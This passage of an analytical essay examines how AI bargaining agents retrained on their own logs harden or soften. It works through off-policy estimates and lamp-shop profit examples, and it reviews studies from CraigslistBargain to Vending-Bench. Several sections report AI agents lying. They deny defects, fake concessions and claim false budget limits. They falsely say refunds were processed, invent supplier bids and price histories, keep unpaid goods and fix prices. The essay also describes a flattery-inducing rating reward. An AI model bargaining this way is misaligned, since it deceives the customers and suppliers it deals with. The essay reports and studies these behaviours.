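where the weight *w* is τ for offers worth more than V and 1 − τ for offers worth less. With τ at 0.5, V for the ten chats is the plain average of £22.50. With τ at 0.9 it is £34.70, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches £50, the best value of any logged offer. The new policy then imitates the log, giving more weight to offers whose value exceeds V.

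These precautions deal only with untried offers. They don't show whether the £900 buyer was typical, and the log still contains only replies to the old policy. Seven buyers wrote that £870 was their limit, but they were writing to an agent that usually gave in. The log contains almost no evidence of what buyers would write to an agent that usually refused.

### Estimating a policy's earnings before deployment

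A firm will want to know what a retrained agent would earn before customers meet it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old agent's log. The standard technique, importance weighting, counts a chat more heavily if the new policy would make that offer more often than the old one did:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)] *r*ᵢ,

where μ is the old policy and *n* the number of chats.

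Suppose the old agent's true probabilities were 70% for accepting £870, 20% for asking £885 and 10% for holding at £900. The proposed agent would accept half the time and ask £885 half the time. Each acceptance in the log gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, each £885 chat gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the £900 chat gets zero. The seven acceptances contribute £100 and the one sale at £885 contributes £87.50. Dividing the total by the ten chats gives £18.75 per chat, so the proposed agent looks worse than the old one.

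The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a small log. If the other £885 buyer had paid instead of leaving, the estimate would have been £27.50 and the firm would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Long conversations make this worse, because the formula multiplies together the ratios from every turn. Five turns with a ratio of 2.5 each give a chat a weight of about 98.

The method fails if the old agent never refused £870, because the probability μ of asking £885 is then zero and the formula would have to divide by it. In practice the sum leaves out the missing chats. Ten acceptances with a weight of 0.5 each give an estimate of £10, as if every buyer who was asked for £885 would walk away. The true figure is £10 + £17.50*q*, where *q* is the fraction of buyers who would pay £885, so it could be anywhere from £10 to £27.50. The firm can narrow that range only if the old agent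 asked for more at least occasionally and the firm knows how often it did.

### Bluffers and poor buyers in the same transcript

Since a deal log doesn't show who was bluffing, every method above must treat a bluffer and an honest buyer alike if they write the same words. This is the hidden-type problem: a buyer's type, meaning what she would really pay, does not appear in the log. The value that Q-learning assigns to asking £885 is

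£35 × P(the buyer would pay £885 | *s*),

an average over everyone who writes that sentence. More data make the average more accurate without separating the people in it. The records of the two buyers differ only if the agent asks for more, and by then it may have lost the honest buyer.

Researchers can see this problem clearly in simulations because they set the buyers' budgets. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three simulated buyers wanted a stroller accessory listed at $34.99. Their hidden budgets were $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, and their opening offers were $9.95, $9.28 and $10.45. The buyer who could afford the list price opened only 50 cents above the buyer with the smallest budget, and the buyer with the middle budget opened lowest. The trained seller picked the buyer with the highest opening offer, who in this case was the only one able to pay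 the list price, and asked for that price in full.

Economists who study real bargaining records can't see what each buyer would have paid either. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen instead use detailed eBay offer data to bound the distribution of buyers' and sellers' private values, under the weak assumption that people accept and reject offers rationally. They find that for the median product, 43% of negotiations end without a deal even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A shop therefore can't conclude that a buyer who left valued the item too little for a deal.

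Some statements in a log can be checked. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains a customer-support agent on 4,270 past conversations without assuming that the human operators' replies were right. A separate verification agent compares the operators' claims with the available evidence. The training reward counts agreement with a claim only if it was verified, and also depends on whether the new agent's own statements match its sources. This works for statements about the refund rules or a customer's account, but a shop can't check "I can't go above £870" this way because it has no record of the customer's budget.

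### CraigslistBargain and the first trained hagglers

Academic work on these methods has relied heavily on CraigslistBargain, a collection of 6,682 dialogues introduced in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The researchers paid online workers to play buyer and seller, using 1,402 real advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Both saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The researchers therefore know each buyer's target, which a shop's log would not contain, although a buyer could agree to pay more than that.

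The workers were encouraged to embellish, and they did. One buyer asked for a lower price, saying she was caring for a very sick mother. The buyer was playing a part, so the story was presumably made up, but a model trained on the dialogues learns only that the appeal came before a certain price.

He et al. had people bargain with agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. They scored prices so that 1 was the agent's target and 0 was halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target. An agent that imitated the dialogues word by word scored −0.32, compared with −0.07 for people bargaining with each other. It gave in quickly because phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" are common in negotiation transcripts.

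The researchers trained a model of a human partner on the same dialogues, and the reinforcement learning agents practised against it. One version, rewarded for its own gain, learned to name its price and refuse to change it. It scored a perfect 1.00, but only 22% of its negotiations ended in agreement, compared with 91% when people negotiated with each other. The simulated partner had usually given in after a few turns of insistence, but real people got annoyed. An agent that combined a learned policy with a hand-written rule to split the difference reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 0.23.

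This is the clearest warning about simulated customers in the early literature. Few buyers or sellers in the dialogues refused to concede anything, so the simulated partner had little basis for predicting how people would react to someone who did.

### CHAI

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a seller directly on the logged dialogues with offline Q-learning instead of using a simulated partner. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on the CraigslistBargain transcripts, with every price replaced by a placeholder. This taught the model to write plausible messages but not to distinguish good deals from bad ones.

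A separate network learned Q from the same log. The reward for a sale was proportional to its price, reaching 10 at the full listing price, and the reward for a rejected deal was −20. To answer a buyer, CHAI generated five candidate messages and five candidate prices, each between 70% and 100% of the previous offer, and scored all 25 combinations with the Q network. It usually picked a high-scoring combination but sometimes a lower-scoring one, because always picking the best made the conversations repetitive. Because the candidates came from the language model, the Q network rarely had to score anything very unlike the log.

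The choice of reward strongly affected how often the seller closed a deal and at what price. In an ablation, a test that changes one part of a system at a time, Verma and colleagues ran 50 negotiations per version against a simple rule-based buyer. With a reward for price alone, CHAI closed 34% of its negotiations and averaged 29% of the listing price, counting failures as zero. With the penalty of 20, it closed 66% and averaged 51%. A version with a larger penalty closed 90% and averaged 68%, the best result against that buyer.

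The same reward would be a poor choice for the mattress shop. Selling at £870 earns 9.26 points and selling at £885 earns 9.41, so an agent should insist on £885 only if more than 99% of buyers would pay it, because insisting risks 20 points to gain 0.15. Measured by the shop's actual gain, insisting is worthwhile if more than about 57% would pay. Removing the penalty for a failed deal would only lower the threshold to 98%, because the reward counts the whole price rather than the amount above £850, below which the shop would rather not sell.

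In the main test, each version of CHAI faced five simulated buyers. The version using conservative Q-learning closed 88.7% of deals and averaged 67% of the listing price. The best comparable agent from He and colleagues closed 80.4% and averaged 66%, so CHAI closed significantly more deals but did not get significantly better prices. Without the value function, the fine-tuned language model closed 32.9% and averaged 21%. The researchers tested three ways of handling untried offers, which gave similar results.

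In a test with people, sixteen unpaid volunteers, with an average age of 24, each negotiated twice with CHAI, twice with an agent from He and colleagues and twice with the plain language model. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5. CHAI scored 4.31 for fluency, 3.91 for coherence, 4.16 for staying on topic and 3.47 for human-likeness, a total of 15.84 out of 20. The language model's total was 12.84 and the older agent's was 11.25. The researchers also recorded prices, but they report only the ratings for this test. The ratings are good evidence that people found CHAI more sensible to talk to, but they don't measure whether it bargained better against them.

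One transcript shows how a buyer could push CHAI's price down. The listing was for a wireless access point at $65, price firm. When the buyer asked whether the price was flexible, CHAI immediately offered $52. It mentioned a scratch that the advertisement did not, agreed to $40, and refused $10. When the buyer pointed out the scratch, CHAI denied that there was one. The buyer then wrote that he couldn't do more than $35, and CHAI accepted. Whether he could have paid $40 is unknown, which is another instance of the hidden-type problem. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward gives CHAI no incentive to be truthful.

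### The eBay agent

CHAI learned from a few thousand role-played conversations. At about the same time, two economists used a much larger log of real negotiations. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) trains an agent on records from eBay's Best Offer listings, where the seller posts a price and each side can make up to three offers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) explain that they didn't train the agent on the site itself because it needed millions of attempts and they could not list millions of items. They instead trained neural networks to imitate eBay's buyers and sellers, and the agent bargained with millions of these simulated people in a couple of days.

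As a buyer, the agent starts lower than people do and bargains longer. As a seller, it rejects most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who opens just below the list price is probably willing to pay it, and many real buyers paid in full after a refusal. According to Green and Plunkett, the agent sold items more often and for higher prices than human sellers, and simple rules taken from its behaviour captured most of the gain.

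This partly addresses the hidden-type problem. A buyer's opening offer reveals something about their limit, and the agent used this information where human sellers had ignored it. It could learn to do so because eBay's records come from many sellers, some of whom refuse generous offers while others accept them. If a firm's only agent always accepted generous offers, its log would contain no such comparison. The signal is also useful only while generous buyers keep opening generously, and the simulated buyers could not learn to stop.

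Green and Plunkett acknowledge two gaps in the records. Buyers and sellers can attach a message to an offer, but the data only show whether there was one. If polite messages lead to acceptance and rude ones to refusal, the simulator can only produce a mixture of acceptances and refusals. Nobody offers $0, so the simulator also has no examples showing that such an offer is useless. They therefore limited the agent to offers that were common in the data. They judge that a subtler remedy, penalising unusual offers inside the simulator, doesn't work well in practice because training alternates between increasing reward and avoiding the penalty.

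By 2023 they considered offline learning the more promising approach. A "clone" would propose offers like those in the data and a "critic" would estimate the value of each, which is close to how CHAI chose its replies. They would still keep a simulator, partly to test the resulting policy.

### Language models trained on dialogue logs since 2025

CHAI's GPT-2 and the eBay simulator are outdated, but recent work on much stronger language models keeps the same basic designs. *DiPS* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to train an agent that persuades people in high-stakes situations. It learns Q(*h*, *z*), the long-term value of adopting persona *z* given the conversation history *h*, rather than a value for every possible sentence. A language model then writes the reply in the chosen persona. Because there are only a few personas, the log can contain many examples of each, which reduces the problem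 of untried actions. A bargaining firm could do the same with a short list of moves, such as accepting, splitting the difference or holding firm.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) trains an agent on logs of human experts' conversations, without a simulator. It breaks each long conversation into single turns and compares each turn with what the expert found out later in the same conversation. The agent gets a reward for a question that heads toward that information, and it also learns when to stop asking. The paper reports that a large commercial service deployed the agent and that it outperformed people on key business measures. The method is harder to apply to haggling, because the rest of a chat shows whether the buyer accepted the offer she received but not how she would have responded to other offers.

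The best-documented bargaining agent in commercial use comes from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to contact hotel managers and persuade them to adjust their prices. In a live comparison over 9,653 conversations, the model reached agreement on 25.3% of the prices it negotiated, compared with 19.3% for the older dialogue system. The company describes a rate of about 25% as comparable to that of its human staff.

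The training reward combined a score from a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies, a language model's grade for each conversation on things like persuasion and following procedure, and fixed rules, such as a ban on internal jargon. The grader and the rules could at most double the preference score or cancel it. The reward did not include the price that a hotel agreed to. Of the 6,632 training examples, business experts collected 252 from live conversations, and language specialists and the company's own negotiators prepared the rest.

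Zeng and colleagues do retrain after deployment. When they see a recurring failure, they edit the grader's instructions or add a rule, then continue the reinforcement learning. This is nearer to the third step of the cycle than anything the vendors of shop and procurement bots have published, but it depends on people noticing that something is wrong. If hotel managers learned to stall for a better price, this would influence the next version only if somebody at Fliggy spotted the pattern and wrote it into the reward.

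## Why the retrained agent hardens, and when it softens

When a firm trains its agent on profit, which Fliggy does not, retraining can harden the agent even if nobody notices that people are exploiting it and no manager decides to make it tougher. As more customers bluff, more discounts go to people who would have paid in full, and at some point the agent earns more by refusing everyone.

### When refusing everyone starts to pay

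A shop pays £60 for a lamp, lists it at £95, and lets its agent cut the price to £75 for anyone who asks. Half the shoppers value the lamp at £100 and half at £80. The £80 shoppers won't pay £95, so they all ask for the discount and tell the truth about why. The £100 shoppers would pay £95 if they had to, but some of them pretend they can't. Let *e* be the share of £100 shoppers who bluff.

The shop earns £35 on a lamp sold at the list price and £15 on a discounted one. If no £100 shopper bluffs, half the customers bring in £35 and half bring in £15, an average of £25. If they all bluff, every customer brings in £15. In between, the average profit per customer is

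½ × 15 + ½ × [15*e* + 35(1 − *e*)] = 25 − 10*e*.

An agent that never concedes sells only to the £100 shoppers and earns ½ × 35 = £17.50 per customer, however many of them would have bluffed. Conceding earns more when 25 − 10*e* > 17.5, which means *e* < 0.75. Above that threshold, an agent trained to maximise profit should refuse every request.

Of every eight customers at that threshold, four ask for a discount truthfully, three bluff and one pays in full. Most of the people asking are therefore still honest when it becomes profitable to refuse them all.

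The £80 shoppers then go without a lamp. Each lost sale would have created £20 of surplus (£80 minus the £60 cost), so hardening destroys £10 of surplus per customer on average. At the threshold the shop's profit is the same either way, so buyers bear the whole loss. The former bluffers pay £20 more each, or £7.50 averaged over all customers, and this replaces the £7.50 the shop used to earn from the £80 shoppers. The £80 shoppers lose the £5 each had gained, or £2.50 on average.

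The threshold depends on the mix of customers and the size of the discount. If λ is the share of shoppers who won't pay the list price, *d* the profit on a discounted sale and *f* the profit on a full-price one, conceding pays as long as *e* is below

λ*d* / [(1 − λ)(*f* − *d*)].

With the numbers above, the threshold is 15/20, or 0.75. If only a third of the shoppers valued the lamp at £80, it would fall to 0.375. If the agent cut the price only to £79, the formula would give 19/16, which is more than 1, so conceding would pay even if everyone bluffed. An agent that can choose the size of its discounts might therefore harden by shrinking them. The £80 shoppers would still buy the lamp, but with only £1 of surplus each.

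### What the log must contain

The agent can't observe *e* directly, but it can learn what share of the people asking would pay £95 after a refusal. This share is *e*/(1 + *e*), which is 3/7 (about 43%) at the threshold. Conceding to someone who asks earns £15, and refusing earns £35 times the share on average, so the two earn the same amount at the same threshold as before.

An agent that has always conceded has no refusals to learn this from, though the average profit in its log will fall from £25 toward £15. A manager might do better than the algorithm. If they remembered that half the customers used to pay the list price and saw that share drop to 12.5%, they could work out that about three-quarters of the £100 shoppers were now bluffing, provided the mix of customers had stayed the same.

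A small number of refusals can also mislead. Suppose the agent turns down requests from 100 customers when *e* is 0.6. Conceding is still the better policy, at £19 per customer against £17.50, and on average 37 or 38 of the 100 will still pay £95. But in about 15% of such samples at least 43 will pay by chance, and a method that relies on the sample will harden the agent too early.

Whether the agent hardens also depends on the training method. Imitation keeps the old agent's rate of concession however many people bluff. Copying only the chats that earned more than £30 leaves no examples of a concession, so the agent learns to refuse everyone, even at *e* = 0.2, when conceding earns £23 per customer. A method that estimates the value of each offer will set the threshold correctly on average, given enough refusals.

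### Rewards that soften the agent

Firms rarely want only the profit on today's sale. If the training reward deducts a penalty *L* for each lost sale, never conceding earns 17.5 − *L*/2 per customer, because half the customers leave. The threshold rises to 0.75 + *L*/20, so a penalty of £5 raises it to 1, and the agent doesn't harden even if every customer bluffs. Such a penalty can make business sense, because the £80 shopper who leaves might have come back for a second lamp, and giving her departure a reward of zero treats her future custom as worthless. But a penalty as large as CHAI's makes an agent give up even good chances of a higher price.

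Satisfaction ratings soften an agent less selectively. A shopper who gets her discount will probably rate the agent higher than one who doesn't. If that difference counts for £2.50 or more in the reward, conceding to everyone earns the highest reward even when every £100 shopper bluffs. A rating bonus half the size of the lost-sale penalty is enough because it applies to twice as many people. A refused bluffer still buys the lamp, so she doesn't trigger the penalty, but she may well leave a bad rating. A successful bluffer is at least as pleased as an honest buyer, so the reward credits the agent for having been exploited.

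In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of release because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The parallel with bargaining is an inference, because a discount costs the shop £20 while flattery costs OpenAI nothing per message. But a shop would see the cost of excessive discounts in its accounts, and there is no comparable record when a chatbot agrees with a bad idea.

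An agent that imitates generous human staff will be soft too, and may grant requests from people the staff would have recognised as opportunists.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning against people

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's AI research group, is the classic demonstration that imitation produces soft negotiators and reward produces hard ones. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of online workers divided a few books, hats and balls. Each worker had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. A model trained to imitate the dialogues wrote fluent English but was, in the researchers' words, "overly willing to compromise".

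They then improved it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the model practising against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The other was planning, in which the agent drafted ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score. These were the results against people, counting failed negotiations as zero:

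| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The toughest agent, in the last row, was the only one to outscore the people it dealt with. When it got a deal, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the compliant imitation agent it was meant to improve on. But it failed to get a deal in more than four negotiations out of ten, so its overall average was slightly below the imitation agent's. People often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a partner who kept rephrasing the same demand.

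This problem did not show up in training. Against the imitation model, the same tough agent scored 8.3 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. A year later, He et al. found the same gap between simulated and human partners with their seller that named a price and stuck to it. A firm that tests a hardened agent only against simulated customers could therefore expect sales to rise when they would actually fall.

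The reward also led some agents to deceive. They first showed interest in an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues point out that people in the dialogues were generally honest, so a model that only imitates them is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, whereas a model that maximises points will produce one when doing so earns more points. The participants in the human tests believed they were dealing with other people. Had they known they were facing a machine, they might have been less offended by its stubbornness, or quicker to give up on it.

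### How the training partner changes the agent

Lewis and colleagues' agent was tough because its practice partner gave in easily. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace this to the training data. About 80% of the dialogues ended in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree to anything. In one practice conversation, the partner accepted a split that gave the learning agent 8 points and itself none. An agent that trains against such a partner never learns that refusing an offer can leave it without a deal.

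Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies in the same game. One was to change the reward by using a formula from economics for people who care about fairness. If the agent scores *x* and the partner scores *y*, the "fair" reward is

*x* − 0.75 × |*x* − *y*|.

The 8–0 split is then worth only 2 to the agent, while an even 5–5 split is worth 5. The other remedy kept the selfish reward, *x* alone, but replaced the practice partner with one trained to be selfish. Any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides scored zero.

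About 100 people then negotiated with each of six agents. The selfish agent trained in the usual way, against the imitation model, failed to reach a deal in 19.8% of conversations. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner failed in 9.7%, and the people negotiating with it earned 6.18 points on average instead of 4.70. The fair agents failed in only 5% to 6% of conversations. The selfish agent trained against a fair partner had the highest failure rate, 24.4%, because its partner had been too accommodating to teach it anything about walking away.

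The agents' own scores ranged from 5.20 to 6.04, and the differences were not statistically significant. The practice partner changed how often talks broke down and how much people got out of them, but the study doesn't show that the softer agents earned more for themselves. When talks ended in a deal, the selfish agents earned more than the fair ones, 6.79 points against 6.28, but they lost that advantage in the talks that broke down.

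When a firm retrains its agent on its own log, the customers in the log take the place of the practice partner. If most of them gave in when the old agent held firm, the new agent will learn that refusing rarely loses a sale. It will learn the opposite from a log with many walkouts, and the reward needs no added penalty for them because a lost sale already earns no profit.

After each conversation, Chawla and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were and how much they liked their partner. People rated the fair agents significantly higher on both, although the selfish agent that had practised with a selfish partner came close. This directly supports the idea that including ratings in a training reward would favour agents that concede more, at least in a one-off game about books and hats.

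### Hardening and softening in one training run

An agent can also harden, soften and harden again as training goes on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to act as a buyer. It practised on 802 real products against a seller played by the same, untrained model. A "verifiable" reward is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, with no human or AI judge. If *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the agreed price, the reward was

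(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

In the lamp example, a shopper with an £80 budget who pays £75 would score 5/20, or 0.25. Failing to reach a deal scored zero, and offering more than the budget scored −1. The researchers also blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget, which gave away how much it could pay. Over the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened so low that the seller kept walking away, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run. From round 20 to 30 the buyer raised its opening offers a little and deals recovered. After that it began opening low again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal because it had become better at keeping the seller talking.

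During the deadlock, the average reward levelled off rather than falling sharply, because a few very good deals made up for the many failures. A firm that watched only the average reward could have released the agent in that state without noticing that it was driving people away.

On 128 products it had not seen in training, the finished agent reached a deal 92.0% of the time, up from 73.4% before training. In completed deals it captured 84% of the available surplus, up from 24%. Against a stronger seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reached a deal 75.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. Liu and colleagues report a score of 0.408 for their agent and 0.182 for GPT-5.4. They describe 0.408 as the average over all negotiations and also as the share of surplus captured in completed ones, which can't both be right if a quarter of the talks failed. If 0.408 is the figure for completed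 deals, the overall average is about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's 0.182.

The agent also became fairly resistant to pleading. Against a seller instructed to beg desperately for a higher price, its reward was 0.695, compared with 0.766 against an ordinary seller. The reward would have been the same if the seller's desperation had been real.

In one transcript, the trained buyer lies about the most it can pay, a bluff that shops have to deal with. Its budget for a $70 beauty product was $56. It opened at $10, raised its offer in steps, and told the seller "$30? I can go no higher", and the seller accepted. The buyer had learned that claiming a false limit works, without anyone teaching it the tactic.

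Every counterpart in the study was a language model, so the 92% deal rate may not carry over to people. Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent lost more than a third of its deals when it negotiated with people instead of a simulated partner. Liu and colleagues' seller walked away from extreme offers, which makes it a better stand-in for a person than a partner that agrees to anything, but it can't take offence or tell others how it was treated.

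### Deception alongside sales

An agent can earn more by exaggerating what it is selling, as well as by refusing discounts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training on sales alone would encourage exaggeration. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who each chose between two pitches for the same product. The researchers then trained each model on the pitch that most customers preferred, which amounts to copying only the best deals. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

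The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The 6.3% is for the version trained on winning pitches, and it means that simulated customers preferred that version's pitch to the original model's at a rate 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Misrepresentation by that version rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% is for the version that also learned the customers' reasons, which had a sales gain of 5.9 points. It is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from roughly 23 to 27 in every 1,024.

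Training on the winning pitches raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, but its sales rose by only 0.08 points. The added deception therefore didn't help Qwen sell more, and the model may have picked it up along with other habits of the winning pitches. After training, one pitch from either Llama or Qwen described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material.

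The models had explicit instructions to remain truthful, and another language model, GPT-4o, checked for misrepresentation. El and Zou also tested the sales gain on people, who preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained on customers' reasons over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

These are one-way sales pitches with no exchange of offers, and the rise in false claims is small in absolute terms. The study matters for bargaining mainly because harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons across its sales, election and social-media tasks, though nobody had rewarded it. A bargaining agent trained on profit could similarly start to invent competing buyers or understate its stock. A customer who caught it doing so would have one more reason to bluff in return.

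### Hard because of instructions

An agent can become ruthless without retraining. Andon Labs, the company that ran the office shop with Anthropic, also tests models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model a vending machine business for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model's challenges include supplier negotiations, adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, according to a description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. Andon Labs runs the models as their developers supply them, so they haven't been trained on the simulation's log.

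The results include much hard and dishonest bargaining. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Claude Opus 4.6 earned a then-record $8,017.59, in part by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182 while making up bids from rival suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. It adds that the simulation doesn't prove how the model would behave in a live business.

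Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models from September. All three deceived suppliers, but none colluded with competitors. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms suppliers had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Their average balances were $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537, respectively.

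The models get the same instructions, so differences in their conduct most likely come from how their developers trained them. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a Claude model that dropped its predecessors' lies about refunds and pressure on competitors, although it still fixed prices in some runs. It also did worse on the benchmark. Its honesty might have reduced its earnings, but according to the report, it also filled its working memory faster and had to compress it more often, which could have hurt its results too. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

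A firm whose agent suddenly drives harder bargains should therefore look at more than the latest training data. Someone may have rewritten the prompt to stress margins, or the vendor may have replaced the underlying model. To separate these causes, the firm can run the old and new models with both the old and new prompts on the same test conversations. If the old model bargains as hard as the new one when given the new prompt, the firm can undo the change by editing a few sentences. If the new model still bargains hard with the old prompt, the cause is in the model. The firm would then have to compare a version retrained on the log with one that was not, to find out whether its customers' bluffs caused the change.

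## How people respond to a harder agent

Suppose the lamp shop's agent now refuses every discount. A shopper who used to get the £95 lamp for £75 can pay the list price, leave, try a stronger bluff, or have her own AI agent haggle. Each choice is recorded differently in the next log, but if she leaves without starting a negotiation, nothing is recorded.

### Giving in

When a shopper gives in, the agent's deal records show a refusal followed by £35 of profit, which is strong evidence for refusing. A shopper who values the lamp at £100 still gains £5 by paying £95, so one who cared only about money would always give in. Many people hold out even when it costs them money.

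In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one of four computer programs. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. In each round, each side got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

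Two of the programs were extortionate. They never cooperated after the student defected, and only sometimes after the student cooperated. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after the student cooperated, and occasionally after the student defected. Against each of the four, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round. Doing so with the harshest program would have earned the student about 19 cents a round and the program about 37.

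Few students accepted that bargain. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated. When a student cooperated 10% less often against the harshest program, the program earned 2.9 cents less per round and the student earned 1.1 cents less. The extortionate programs still earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. A firm that judged its agent by whether it earned more than the customer would therefore have picked the less profitable program.

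People may give in more readily when they know they are facing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the most extreme extortionate and generous programs. They varied the length of the game, 60 or 500 rounds, and whether the students knew they were playing a program. Among students who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. These students cooperated with the extortionate program in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Among students who knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. Among students who did not know, the generous program earned more at either length.

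Someone buying one lamp doesn't get 500 rounds of practice, as the students did. A supplier that renegotiates with the same client's agent every few months gets more practice than the shopper, but still far less than the students. The students also couldn't leave the game, whereas a shopper can buy her lamp elsewhere.

The balance of power also affects how people respond. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger players could replace a partner. Those who extorted earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, compared with 22.1 each when the stronger player did not extort. A large retailer that can drop a small supplier has similar power, so a purchasing agent's log may contain more cases of people giving in than a shop bot's.

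Unlike a shop's agent, the programs in these experiments did not earn money for anyone. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied a program that did, using five two-player games and 2,905 people. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the two participants, who kept whatever it earned. The game most like a final offer was the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal.

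People offered about 6% less when ChatGPT, rather than a person, would decide whether to accept. When ChatGPT made the offer, the smallest amount they would accept rose by about 1%. They trusted the other player in 62% of cases when ChatGPT decided and in 74% when a person did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated in 49% of cases with ChatGPT and 56% with a person. When they could not tell who was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward people.

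If this carries over to shops, buyers would probably make lower opening offers to a bot than to a human seller, but would reject its offers hardly any more often just because it is a bot. The games were one-off decisions, so they measure how people treat a machine at first and provide little evidence of how they react once it bargains harder.

### Customers who leave no record

When a shopper leaves a chat after the bot refuses a discount, perhaps only to hold out for a better offer next time, the firm records a refusal followed by no sale, which counts against refusing when it retrains the bot. Shoppers who never open a chat because they have heard that the bot never gives discounts are missing from this data.

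If the log leaves out shoppers who walk away, it can make refusing a discount look more profitable than conceding when the opposite is true. Suppose 50 shoppers value the lamp at £100 and 50 value it at £80, and half of the £100 shoppers bluff. The agent then gets 75 requests for a discount, 50 honest and 25 not. Conceding earns £15 on each. Refusing earns £35 from each of the 25 bluffers and nothing from the rest, an average of £11.67 per request. If the log contains all 75 refusals, a method that estimates the value of each offer will go back to offering the discount.

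Now suppose 30 of the £80 shoppers stay away. The log then has 45 requests, 25 of which end in a sale at full price. Refusing appears to earn £19.44 a request, more than the £15 from conceding, so retraining keeps the agent hard. But counting the absent shoppers, the shop makes £17.50 per shopper and would make £20 if it conceded.

More generally, if a share *s* of the £80 shoppers stay away, refusing looks better than conceding once the share of £100 shoppers who bluff passes

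0.75 × (1 − *s*).

With nobody missing, this is the true threshold of 0.75. With 60% of the honest shoppers missing, it is 0.3. The shop could notice in its traffic figures that chats have fallen from 75 to 45, but a quiet month or a new competitor could also explain the fall.

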